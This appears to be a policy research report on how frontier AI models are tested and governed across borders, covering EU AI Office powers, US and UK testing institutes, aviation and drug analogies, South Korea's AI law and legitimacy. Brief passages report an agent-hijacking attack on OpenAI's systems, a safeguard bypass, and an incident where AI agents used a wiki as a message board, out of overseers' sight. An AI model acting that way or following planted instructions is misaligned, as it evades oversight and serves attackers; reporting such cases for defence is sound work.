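| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested it by September | Access in September |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it before public release | Access by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No test before release | No access at launch |

Late access is still useful for defence. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that European officials no longer have to rely solely on the developer's assessment, and ENISA can warn hospitals and power companies about what it finds. But ENISA got access three months after launch, too late for its tests to influence how Anthropic released Mythos 5. ENISA also cannot order changes to a model under the AI Act. That power belongs to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office.

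### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. It can use this power when the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk.

If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can order the developer to act under Article 93. Cornelißen explains that a structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing testers access to a model even if it has broken no safety rule.

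In May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would use these powers to get Mythos if necessary. But the powers apply to models on the EU market, and Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos there. In August The Next Web described the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, which is hard to reconcile with Caroli's reading unless the model already counts as on the market for some other reason.

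A model may fall under EU rules in at least two ways even if the public there cannot buy it. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer's internal use of a model counts if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Supplying the model to a business partner in Europe may also count. Project Glasswing has reportedly had members in Germany since June, which gives the AI Office a reasonable claim over the versions they received. Its claim over Mythos 5.1 was much weaker at launch, when only American organisations could use it. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU, which leaves the legal position of each unclear.

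The Act does not give the AI Office the kind of pre-release access the American government gets, even to models that will be sold in Europe. A developer that follows the Code of Practice sends the Office a report around the time of release, which includes the tests the developer ran. The Office gets the model to test for itself only if it asks.

So far the Office has mainly asked for information. In August it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 developers, with questions about safety, security, copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not already talking to the Office informally. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

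The Office also receives reports of serious incidents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported one in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires developers to report such incidents "without undue delay".

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk, the Office has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the companies' formal answers are also insufficient, the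 Office will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. In November, the civil society groups behind the open letter on enforcement urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and market removal.

### Products that changed after a test

The clearest public example of a test changing a product comes from the United States. In September 2025 OpenAI described an attack that CAISI built against its systems. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The attack got past several layers of protection and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

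NIST reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements after tests that CAISI carried out with UK AISI. This report and the British account of weaknesses that OpenAI fixed in GPT-5 are good evidence that government testers can change what users abroad receive.

Other evidence is less direct. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Safeguards are getting stronger, but the developers' own work may account for most of the improvement. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Its published evaluation of Mythos Preview contains scores and advice for organisations on defending themselves, but it mentions no change that Anthropic made to the model.

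### Who uses another country's results

People outside government have started to cite UK AISI as an independent check on developers' claims. CMS did so when it discussed Mythos. Stephenson Harwood explained the tests to its clients and noted that the institute could compare Mythos with earlier models because it had run the same kinds of tests since 2023. These readers use the results to judge how worried they should be, not to decide whether a model may enter a market.

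The AI Office also seems to have relied on other people's evidence. Sioli told the Parliament in May that the Office's analysis showed "significant capabilities" in Mythos, although the Office had no access to the model. The evidence available from others by then included Anthropic's claims and the British results.

Yet the EU spent months more negotiating to test Mythos itself. It may have wanted to find flaws in European systems as well as measure the model, and a published British score would not help it find those flaws. The White House also wanted its own agencies to go first, although the United States and Britain work closely together. Governments seem willing to learn from foreign tests but reluctant to let them replace their own.

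No AI regulator or bank supervisor is known to have formally accepted a result from CAISI or UK AISI in place of its own assessment. Doing so would be hard because the institutes do not pass or fail models. For example, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

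The model's score also depended on how much computing the testers allowed. Its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the testers expected more computing to improve them further. A Brazilian bank that read the report would learn that Mythos could finish the simulated attack in three out of ten attempts. The bank could not rule out that an attacker with a larger budget would do better, or conclude that its own defences would hold.

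Secrecy limits reliance on the American results even more, because other governments cannot rely on a classified benchmark or on results that CAISI has not published. They may still trust that the US government would stop a very dangerous model.

### The international network

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes partly to make their tests easier to compare. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not Brazil. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

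In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, ability in several languages and how often it made things up when answering questions about a text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes that word the instructions differently or use different settings may get different scores for the same model, so a country that relies on someone else's score also needs to know how the testers got it. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

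Llama was a convenient choice because anyone could download it. The network has no power to get its members access to a hosted model, so a Kenyan institute that wants to test Mythos still has to ask Anthropic and probably needs the US government's approval. The US and UK governments have gone further in their joint work. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which shows that two institutes can agree on a method.

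The network may also make American officials suspicious. The Next Web writes that, in the view McBride attributes to Washington, institutes that depend on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Countries have relied on one another's aircraft inspections for much longer. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country accepts another's certificate of airworthiness if the rules behind it meet an agreed international minimum. In practice, the authority in the manufacturer's home country examines a new design in detail, and other authorities validate its certificate by checking selected points. For Boeing aircraft, the home authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

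The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not told the FAA's experts enough about how the final version worked, and foreign authorities largely relied on the American approval. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

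China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had done so. The EU's aviation regulator then insisted on its own review of the design and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did.

This history shows a risk of having CAISI test models on behalf of the world. The FAA had decades of experience, binding rules and the power to refuse a certificate, but it still missed the problem because it depended on the manufacturer for information, just as AI testers depend on developers. Until 1996 the law also required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. CAISI now has a similar dual role, testing American models while protecting their developers from foreign regulation.

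Foreign authorities had kept the power to ground the 737 MAX and the engineers to check the repair. A country that relies on another's AI tests and has no testers of its own could still order companies to stop using a model, but it would struggle to judge whether a repaired version was safe.

### Medicines

In drug regulation, a small regulator can give weight to a larger one's assessment while still making its own decision and remaining responsible for it. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls this reliance, and distinguishes it from recognition, in which a regulator accepts another's decision as sufficient. Singapore, for example, offers a shorter review for drugs that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency have already approved. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, has had rules since 2022 for using the analyses of foreign authorities it considers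 equivalent.

Three practices help drug regulators rely on each other's reviews. The WHO assesses regulators against a common benchmark, so a small country can tell whose work to trust. Large regulators explain their decisions in assessment reports that others can read. A company that wants a shorter review based on a foreign authority's work must show that its drug is the same as the one that authority examined, usually down to the formula and the manufacturing site.

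Frontier models lack most of these arrangements, and those that exist are informal.

| | Aircraft and medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Common requirements | International minimum standards | Each institute chooses its own tests |
| Result | An approval or a refusal | Scores and descriptions, with no pass mark |
| Product | A fixed design or formula, with controls on changes | A hosted model that the developer can change at any time |
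| Evidence | Authorities share or publish their reasons | Some results are public and others classified |
| Check on the tester | International audits or WHO benchmarking | No equivalent |
| Problems after approval | Established channels for warning other authorities | Separate reports to separate governments |

Showing that the product is the same may be the hardest of these to copy. Anvisa can ask a drug company for proof that the tablets sold in Brazil match the ones European experts examined. UK AISI and CAISI often test a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, while the freight company in São Paulo uses it with safeguards that the developer may have changed the previous week. To rely on tests of a hosted model, a Brazilian authority would need to know which version the testers used, which safeguards were on and what the developer had changed since.

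Warnings about problems after release would be easier to arrange. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. Neither requirement is known to oblige anyone to pass those reports on to Brazil.

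## How far foreign laws and company policies have followed

A government can copy another country's laws even if it cannot see that country's test results. People who claim that a law has spread often confuse citing, copying and complying. A company cites the EU AI Act when it names the Act in its annual report, but it complies only if it does what the Act requires. A legislature copies the Act when it passes a similar rule because of the European one. A similar rule alone doesn't prove copying, because two legislatures can arrive at the same rule independently.

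### Four channels into foreign law

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels by which EU rules can pass into other countries' laws.

They expected simple copying to be the most influential channel for AI, with a government adopting a foreign law because it seems to solve a problem both countries have. Chile's AI bill is a recent attempt at this. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text closely followed the EU AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. CEPA names Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to the European model, but Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 and Brazil's has been before its congress for more than three years.

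Governments that drew on the EU's rules for frontier models before August 2026 were imitating the rules rather than learning from their results, because the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

International bodies also influence national AI policy. Nigeria's national AI strategy of September 2025 drew explicitly on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, according to *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Kenya and Ghana also used the Recommendation for their 2025 strategies. UNESCO has an interest in reporting its own influence, but the Nigerian strategy names the Recommendation as a source, which is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the two documents. However, the Recommendation sets out ethical principles for AI in general, and national strategies do not bind developers. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024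 is a binding treaty, but it also covers AI in general. Eight of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had negotiated or signed it, and none took on a duty specific to general-purpose models as a result.

Companies can also spread a rule abroad by lobbying for a standard they already meet. No company is known to have lobbied a foreign government in 2025 or 2026 to copy the AI Act. OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws is similar, but within one country. South Korea faced pressure in the other direction. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, urged the country to replace mandatory labels on AI-generated content with voluntary standards, arguing that labels are fragile and differ between countries, but South Korea kept the requirement.

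Finally, a country may adopt a rule to get something in return. Norway belongs to the EU's single market under a treaty that requires it to adopt the relevant EU laws, and in June 2025 its government published a draft law to apply the AI Act. Few countries have such a treaty. The EU offered more countries a reward for having privacy laws like its own, by making it easier to transfer personal data to them from Europe. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. The United States has used access to chips as a reward, and the United Arab Emirates accepted its conditions, but as terms of export rather than as an Emirati law on AI safety.

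### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

For their study of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues examined the original legal texts in June and July 2026, with AI models helping to extract passages. They generally counted each section of a document as one provision and sorted the provisions into four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
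- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

For each provision, the researchers recorded who had to act, whether the document was binding and what happened to anyone who ignored it. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. They conclude that countries are converging on the form of their provisions but differ in how much legal force they give them. Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of the areas, but only 85 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil together have 44 of the 85, and ten jurisdictions have none.

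The gap is widest in evaluation, where only six of 136 provisions are in binding law. Ninety allow or require an organisation to assess itself, and most specify a type of test but not what result would count as a failure. Of the 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting incidents, 19 set no consequence for failing to do so.

As Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, other countries have adopted the EU AI Act's category of high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical care. But no country in the sample has adopted by name the Act's category of general-purpose models, which is the part that applies to frontier developers.

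A count of binding provisions can mislead. Brazil has 18, all in three documents on criminal, judicial or electoral matters, and none requires an American developer to test the model behind the freight company's customs software. One of them, for example, requires Brazilian courts to report problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours.

A rule can also have more force than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The 22 per cent figure measures how much of the text is legally binding, and the researchers did not observe compliance. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which made the EU likely to appear the most complete.

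### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the hardest case for the claim that countries differ in how much legal force they give safety practices, because only it and the EU, among the jurisdictions in the sample, have written their own binding duties for developers of the most capable models. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. South Korea may have been the first country with such duties, but the EU's had applied since August 2025.

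South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company whose system falls into the "high-performance" class to identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the company may also have to report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law covers foreign systems that affect users in Korea, so American developers cannot avoid it by operating only from the United States.

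| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this | At least 10²⁶ operations, and the model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required |
| Testing the model against attack | Required | Recommended in guidelines |
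| Serious incidents | Developer must report them to the AI Office | No reporting channel in the Act or its decree |
| Prohibited practices | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine for frontier developers | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at five times the EU's threshold but half of Korea's. Normally, its developer would have to assess systemic risks under the EU's rules but would have no obligations under Korea's high-performance rules.

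Korea's duties are legally binding, but a $20,000 fine would not worry a frontier developer. The government has also promised not to impose penalties for at least the first year, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. A developer may comply anyway, either to avoid a dispute with the ministry or because it has already done the work for the EU or under its own policy. In the latter case, Korean law would appear to have caused work that the developer had done for other reasons.

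Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Korea requires developers to evaluate their models. Their summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty to evaluate, but their discussion of evaluation counts Article 30 of the Korean law as one. The summary seems more accurate, because the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation heads Article 30 "Support for verification and certification" and the next two articles "Obligation". A developer could hardly assess a model's risks under Article 32 without testing the model, but the developer can choose the tests. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes guidelines that list red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, as good practice.

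Korea therefore supports the claim about force, although it has only some of the elements of force. Its rules are binding, but they carry no heavy fine, don't require incident reports and don't clearly require testing.

It is harder to establish whether Korea copied the EU. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* finds tiers of risk and transparency duties in both the Korean and EU laws. *Korea's New AI Law*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that the Korean law does not descend from the European one, partly because it does not single out general-purpose AI. That is true of the wording, but the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will in practice catch mainly general-purpose models. That threshold is the American one, not the EU's. An analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds articles similar to both the EU's Act and Canada's failed bill.

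Siegmann and Anderljung warn that resemblance does not prove influence, because two governments may respond to the same problem in the same way. They suggest checking which law came first and then tracing how one affected the other. The EU adopted its Act several months before Korea's parliament voted, so influence is possible, but proof would have to come from earlier drafts or the officials who wrote them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes regulators who are unsure what works, watch one another and borrow selectively. This account fits the Korean law better than wholesale copying does. Korea could have taken its tiers from Europe and its threshold from America, and left out the bans because it wanted to promote its own AI industry.

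### What 96 companies say about the EU AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied how companies govern their use of AI. They favoured large companies in industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, and aimed for about 60 per cent from developed markets. They used a language model to extract only explicit statements from the companies' public documents, including annual reports and privacy policies. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries.

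The original report covers 2,972 companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* describes a later analysis, from July 2026, that counts 2,973 and adds where the companies citing the Act are based. Its main finding is that nearly half of this small group are outside the EU.

| Group | Share of the group above | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | | 2,973 |
| Say they follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% | about 386 |
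| Cite the EU AI Act as that framework | 53% | about 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | about 96 |

The 96 companies are about 3 per cent of the sample, though the true number could be from about 91 to 102 because the published percentages are rounded. About 34 of them (35 per cent) are American. North America, Asia and the European countries outside the EU together account for roughly 92 per cent, which leaves about eight companies in Latin America, Africa and Australasia combined.

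Hajdari writes that only 13 per cent of companies have a formal framework, but the original report counts companies that publicly say they follow one, which leaves out any that follow one without saying so. The original report also gives this share as 28.7 per cent in one place, next to a statement that nearly nine in ten companies make no such commitment, which fits only the 13 per cent figure.

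Companies that follow a framework cite the EU AI Act far more often than its American counterpart, the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Only 12 per cent of them, about 46 companies, cite the NIST framework. This supports the idea that binding law attracts more attention than voluntary guidance, at least among companies that discuss the subject.

The study is weaker evidence for a Brussels Effect. Hajdari's article opens by claiming that the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, then explains that the Act applies to anyone whose AI systems are used in the EU. A New York bank that uses AI to screen job applicants in Paris will have to obey the rules for high-risk systems once they take effect. If the bank cites the Act, it may be describing a law that binds it. A de facto Brussels Effect would mean that the bank also followed those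 rules for applicants in São Paulo, which the study did not examine.

The figures also show a gap between citing the Act and complying with it. According to Hajdari, companies that cite the Act tend to have an AI strategy and board oversight. But even among those most engaged with it, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Some may be waiting for the delayed rules on high-risk systems, which companies can cite now but don't have to follow until they take effect.

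Most companies in the sample use AI but do not build frontier models. An energy company can mention the Act in its annual report without affecting how Anthropic tests Claude.

### How to measure the effect of American release decisions

Neither study measures what happens abroad when the US government delays or withdraws a model. The foundation's original report covers disclosures for 2025, before Washington had restricted any model. Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting documents on 30 July 2026, less than seven weeks after the order against Anthropic, and few governments can write a law that quickly. Schwab and colleagues also left out national security rules, which other governments might well use to respond.

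A study of the models themselves could start with ordinary business accounts in Brazil, Germany, South Korea and the United States. Every week, researchers would send each leading model the same 1,000 requests, most of them harmless programming tasks of the kind safeguards sometimes block by mistake. They would record whether the model was available, which version answered and how often it refused.

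When the US government next restricted a model, the researchers would compare it with one the order did not cover, because an order like the one in June affects all countries at once and they could not rely on comparing countries. Suppose the restricted model refused 4 per cent of requests from São Paulo before the order and 9 per cent after the model became available again, while the other model's refusals rose from 4 to 5 per cent. The order would then account for about four percentage points of the increase, provided nothing else had affected just one of the models. If refusals rose equally in Berlin, Seoul and San Francisco, the American order would have changed the product worldwide.

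The same approach would work for company policies. Researchers could ask a few hundred foreign companies for their AI contracts and continuity plans from before and after a suspension. If companies that had used the suspended model added a second supplier much more often than similar companies that had used a different model, the suspension would be the likely reason. For laws, researchers would have to compare successive drafts and interview the people who wrote them, as with Korea.

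Companies may refuse to share their contracts, and a developer may update its model for unrelated reasons in the same week as an order. The greater difficulty is that the weekly requests have to begin before the next restriction, because nobody can find out afterwards what the old version would have refused.

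## Who should decide for users in other countries

Even if researchers had run those weekly requests and could show exactly what an American order changed for customers in São Paulo, the results would not show whether American officials had any right to change it. The US government and Anthropic can each change what the freight company's customs software does, although Brazilians did not elect that government and the freight company does not own Anthropic.

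Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as the "widespread belief among those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully". By this definition, a company can build a perfectly safe model and still lack legitimacy. Abiri's example is social media, which let far more people publish and find an audience, but many of those people came to ask why a few companies should set the rules for speech. People can also accept a bad ruler or reject a good one, so it also matters whether a user abroad would have good reason to accept the decision.

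### Four possible deciders

When a model is dangerous, the US government has a strong claim to decide for users in other countries. Its agencies hold secret intelligence about attackers, it can act within days, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* sets out the democratic part of this argument through Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon accepted Claude on its classified networks, along with Anthropic's ban on using it for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. Fried explains the Pentagon's side of the argument, which is that democracies leave the political and legal judgement of what counts as a weapon to legislatures, courts and military authorities, and that a supplier able to suspend its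 service in a crisis would have a veto over them.

This is a good reason to prefer elected officials to a company's terms of service, but American officials answer to American voters. Brazilians can rely on them when both countries face the same danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They have less reason to rely on them when the officials decide which hospitals get a new defensive tool first, because a Brazilian hospital may lose its place to an American one.

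The developer knows the model best because it trained it and sees how people misuse it, and it can also repair it. It earns money in many countries, so it has a reason to care about customers whom American officials can ignore. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a careful company can raise standards at its competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, the companies take much more interest in those practices.

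Even people inside Anthropic do not think this is enough. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warns in an essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company can put the public at risk. In May, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI that rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". According to Fried, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at its presentation that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because competition and money shape what they build.

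A company can make its decisions fairer by copying public institutions. Meta, for example, created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about posts and publishes reasons, much as a court does. Abiri accepts that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary. They improve how Meta uses its power over speech, but they cannot justify Meta having that power.

The user's own government can argue that it should decide because its people bear the harm. Brazilian officials, for example, know which ports would stop if customs software failed, and voters can punish them for a bad decision. Countries also worry about different risks. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), the African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers environmental damage, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge. American and British tests of frontier models mostly check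 whether the models can help with hacking and weapons.

Many governments are not ready to use this authority. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 73 of 135 countries had a national AI policy or an equivalent. Developed countries averaged 55 out of 100 and developing countries 27. Where developing countries had a framework in force, the index found evidence of implementation in only 45 per cent of cases. National control also has limits that more funding would not remove. Brazil can ban a model but cannot make an American company supply one, and a strict Brazilian rule does not stop a hacker who uses the same model from another country. Some governments would also use control over AI against their own citizens.

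A shared international body might represent everyone affected if none of these parties does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for evaluation criteria that countries can compare, and the United Nations held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

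Such a body would probably be slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares today's political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and nearly 200 governments would take longer to decide than one. Membership is also a problem, since only two members of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya and Singapore, come from the Global South, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could work quickly, but it connects the two governments whose companies build the models and leaves out most of the people who use them.

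These claims conflict less if different bodies make different decisions. An emergency order has to come from someone who can act within days, which for now means the developer or its home government. Brazil should decide whether a Brazilian court or hospital uses a model. An international body has the best claim to set minimum tests for dangers that cross borders, because it can do that work before an emergency. The hardest decision is who gets early access when it is scarce, because the American government has the power to decide and a direct interest in favouring its own side.

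### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI wrote its critique in June 2026, soon after the suspension of Fable and Mythos. It accepts that security agencies have a legitimate interest in frontier models and that staged release can be sensible, but it objects that a few people now decide who gets access, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

Critics of fragmentation object that every developer and government sets its own terms for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate schemes for security researchers, and some of those researchers do not know what kind of access they have or how far they may test the model. The EU's Code of Practice is also unclear, because it asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. Some variety is useful while nobody knows which scheme works best, but researchers cannot give much assurance if they don't know what their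 tests left out.

Exclusion affects every country except the United States. The complaint about exclusion is strongest for the most capable hacking models, which European and British testers have had to wait for. It is weaker for general products, because Fable returned to customers in Brazil and the United States at the same time.

RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government can make a company's products serve its own ends. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with Washington alone. A company that the Pentagon has just blacklisted can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request, and its competitors have a reason to agree because being a trusted partner may help them win government contracts. RUSI thinks a shared standard would help companies resist. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint response to the NSA's request about cryptography in December offers some support for this view.

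### The case for a secret threshold

RUSI calls the contrast between American and European access to models "arguably the heart of the matter". The NSA's director sets the American threshold in secret, while a published law defines the AI Office's powers, so a developer can object when a demand exceeds them.

Washington has real reasons for secrecy. Fried describes its rationale as non-proliferation, the idea behind limiting the spread of weapons technology. American officials fear that rivals will copy the abilities of American models, such as by training their own models on the American models' answers. Attackers could learn from a published hacking benchmark which techniques worry American agencies most, and a rival state could learn what those agencies know how to test. Developers might also train a model to score just below the benchmark's threshold.

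The EU can publish its threshold more safely because a figure of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training gives an attacker no useful information. It is also a crude measure, since a model trained with less computing may be better at hacking than one trained with more. The American benchmark is meant to measure the dangerous ability itself, so publishing it would reveal more to an attacker.

But these reasons apply mainly to the contents of the test. An examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus, the date and the rules for appeals. The White House could publish who decides, which kinds of ability they consider, how long a review can last and what a developer must do to end a restriction. OpenAI already publishes descriptions of the abilities it considers too dangerous to release without safeguards, and UK AISI publishes scores from its hacking tests. Both would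 have good reason to stop if such information helped attackers much.

Publishing the reasons for a particular decision is harder. In June the government was worried about a specific way past Fable's safeguards, and describing it on the first day could have helped attackers use it. That reason for secrecy mostly disappeared once Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique. Officials could have published their findings then, with the dangerous details removed.

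RUSI accepts that some access will remain classified and suggests that governments develop a common template for it. It also asks whether the government needs 30 days for a security review or whether that was "simply the period that proved negotiable". Officials could answer without revealing any test questions. However, the Commission's silence about which versions of Mythos are available in the EU shows that European practice is less open than European law.

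### Countries with little say in either system

Other countries can read a published rule without having had a part in writing it. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set standards that the "Global Majority" has to follow in practice. They use the term for socially and economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They also argue that the Brussels Effect pushes these countries towards laws that may not suit their economies or their capacity to enforce them. People in Brazil can therefore see the same problem in American secrecy and European openness.

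Their objection also covers many international agreements. They want poorer countries involved from the start, rather than invited to the sidelines of a meeting or asked to sign a text that others have already drafted. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that even taking part in the negotiations may not be enough. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped draft it, but no Global Majority country had signed by July 2025.

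Regional agreements are one alternative. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an African declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda. The declaration gives them a common negotiating position, but it cannot give a Kenyan tester access to a model that Anthropic and the US government have restricted.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A foreign user could accept a decision by another country's government more easily if it came with a warning, an explanation and a way to challenge it. American law offers similar protections to people whose interests the government takes away. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) summarises them as notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. But the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

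Anthropic can at least go to an American court. In March a judge in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, although in April an appeals court in Washington refused its request to suspend the measure. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and argued that the export directive exceeded the authority granted by every law that might support it, according to Rasser. The São Paulo company lost its service on a Friday night, could read only Anthropic's account of the reasons, and had no office in Washington to complain to.

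Four proposals would improve on this to different degrees.

| Proposal | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantee | If the agreement sets a notice period | To the other government, if the agreement requires them | Between governments |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | Applicants know the rules in advance | A rejected applicant can compare itself with the criteria | Only if the scheme adds one |
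| Rasser's review agency | A scheduled review, except in emergencies | Written findings, partly unclassified | In American courts |
| Amodei's legislation | Depends on the process Congress writes | Depends on the process Congress writes | Depends on the process Congress writes |

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee could have given Brazilian companies time to switch to a backup. Governments may have to concede a lot in return, because Washington can ask for security commitments or limits on cooperation with China, and small countries have little to bargain with. If Washington broke its promise, the freight company would have to hope that Brazilian diplomats took up its case.

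The details of a guarantee would matter a great deal. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) studied ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI and found that six did not state how long the access lasts. Between five and seven left it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. A hospital that defends its network with the model would need both points settled, even if a university could accept the uncertainty for a research project.

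Publishing criteria for trusted partners would be cheaper and faster. RUSI suggests that governments and developers agree on minimum disclosures now and leave formal standards for later. A Brazilian power company could then show that it met the same conditions as an American one. But if nobody has to reconsider a refusal, the criteria will only help the company complain.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) goes beyond disclosure and supports a government power to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In Rasser's outline of such a process, Congress would create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, to review frontier models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would check a claimed danger within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary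 measure. It would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The government would bear the burden of proof.

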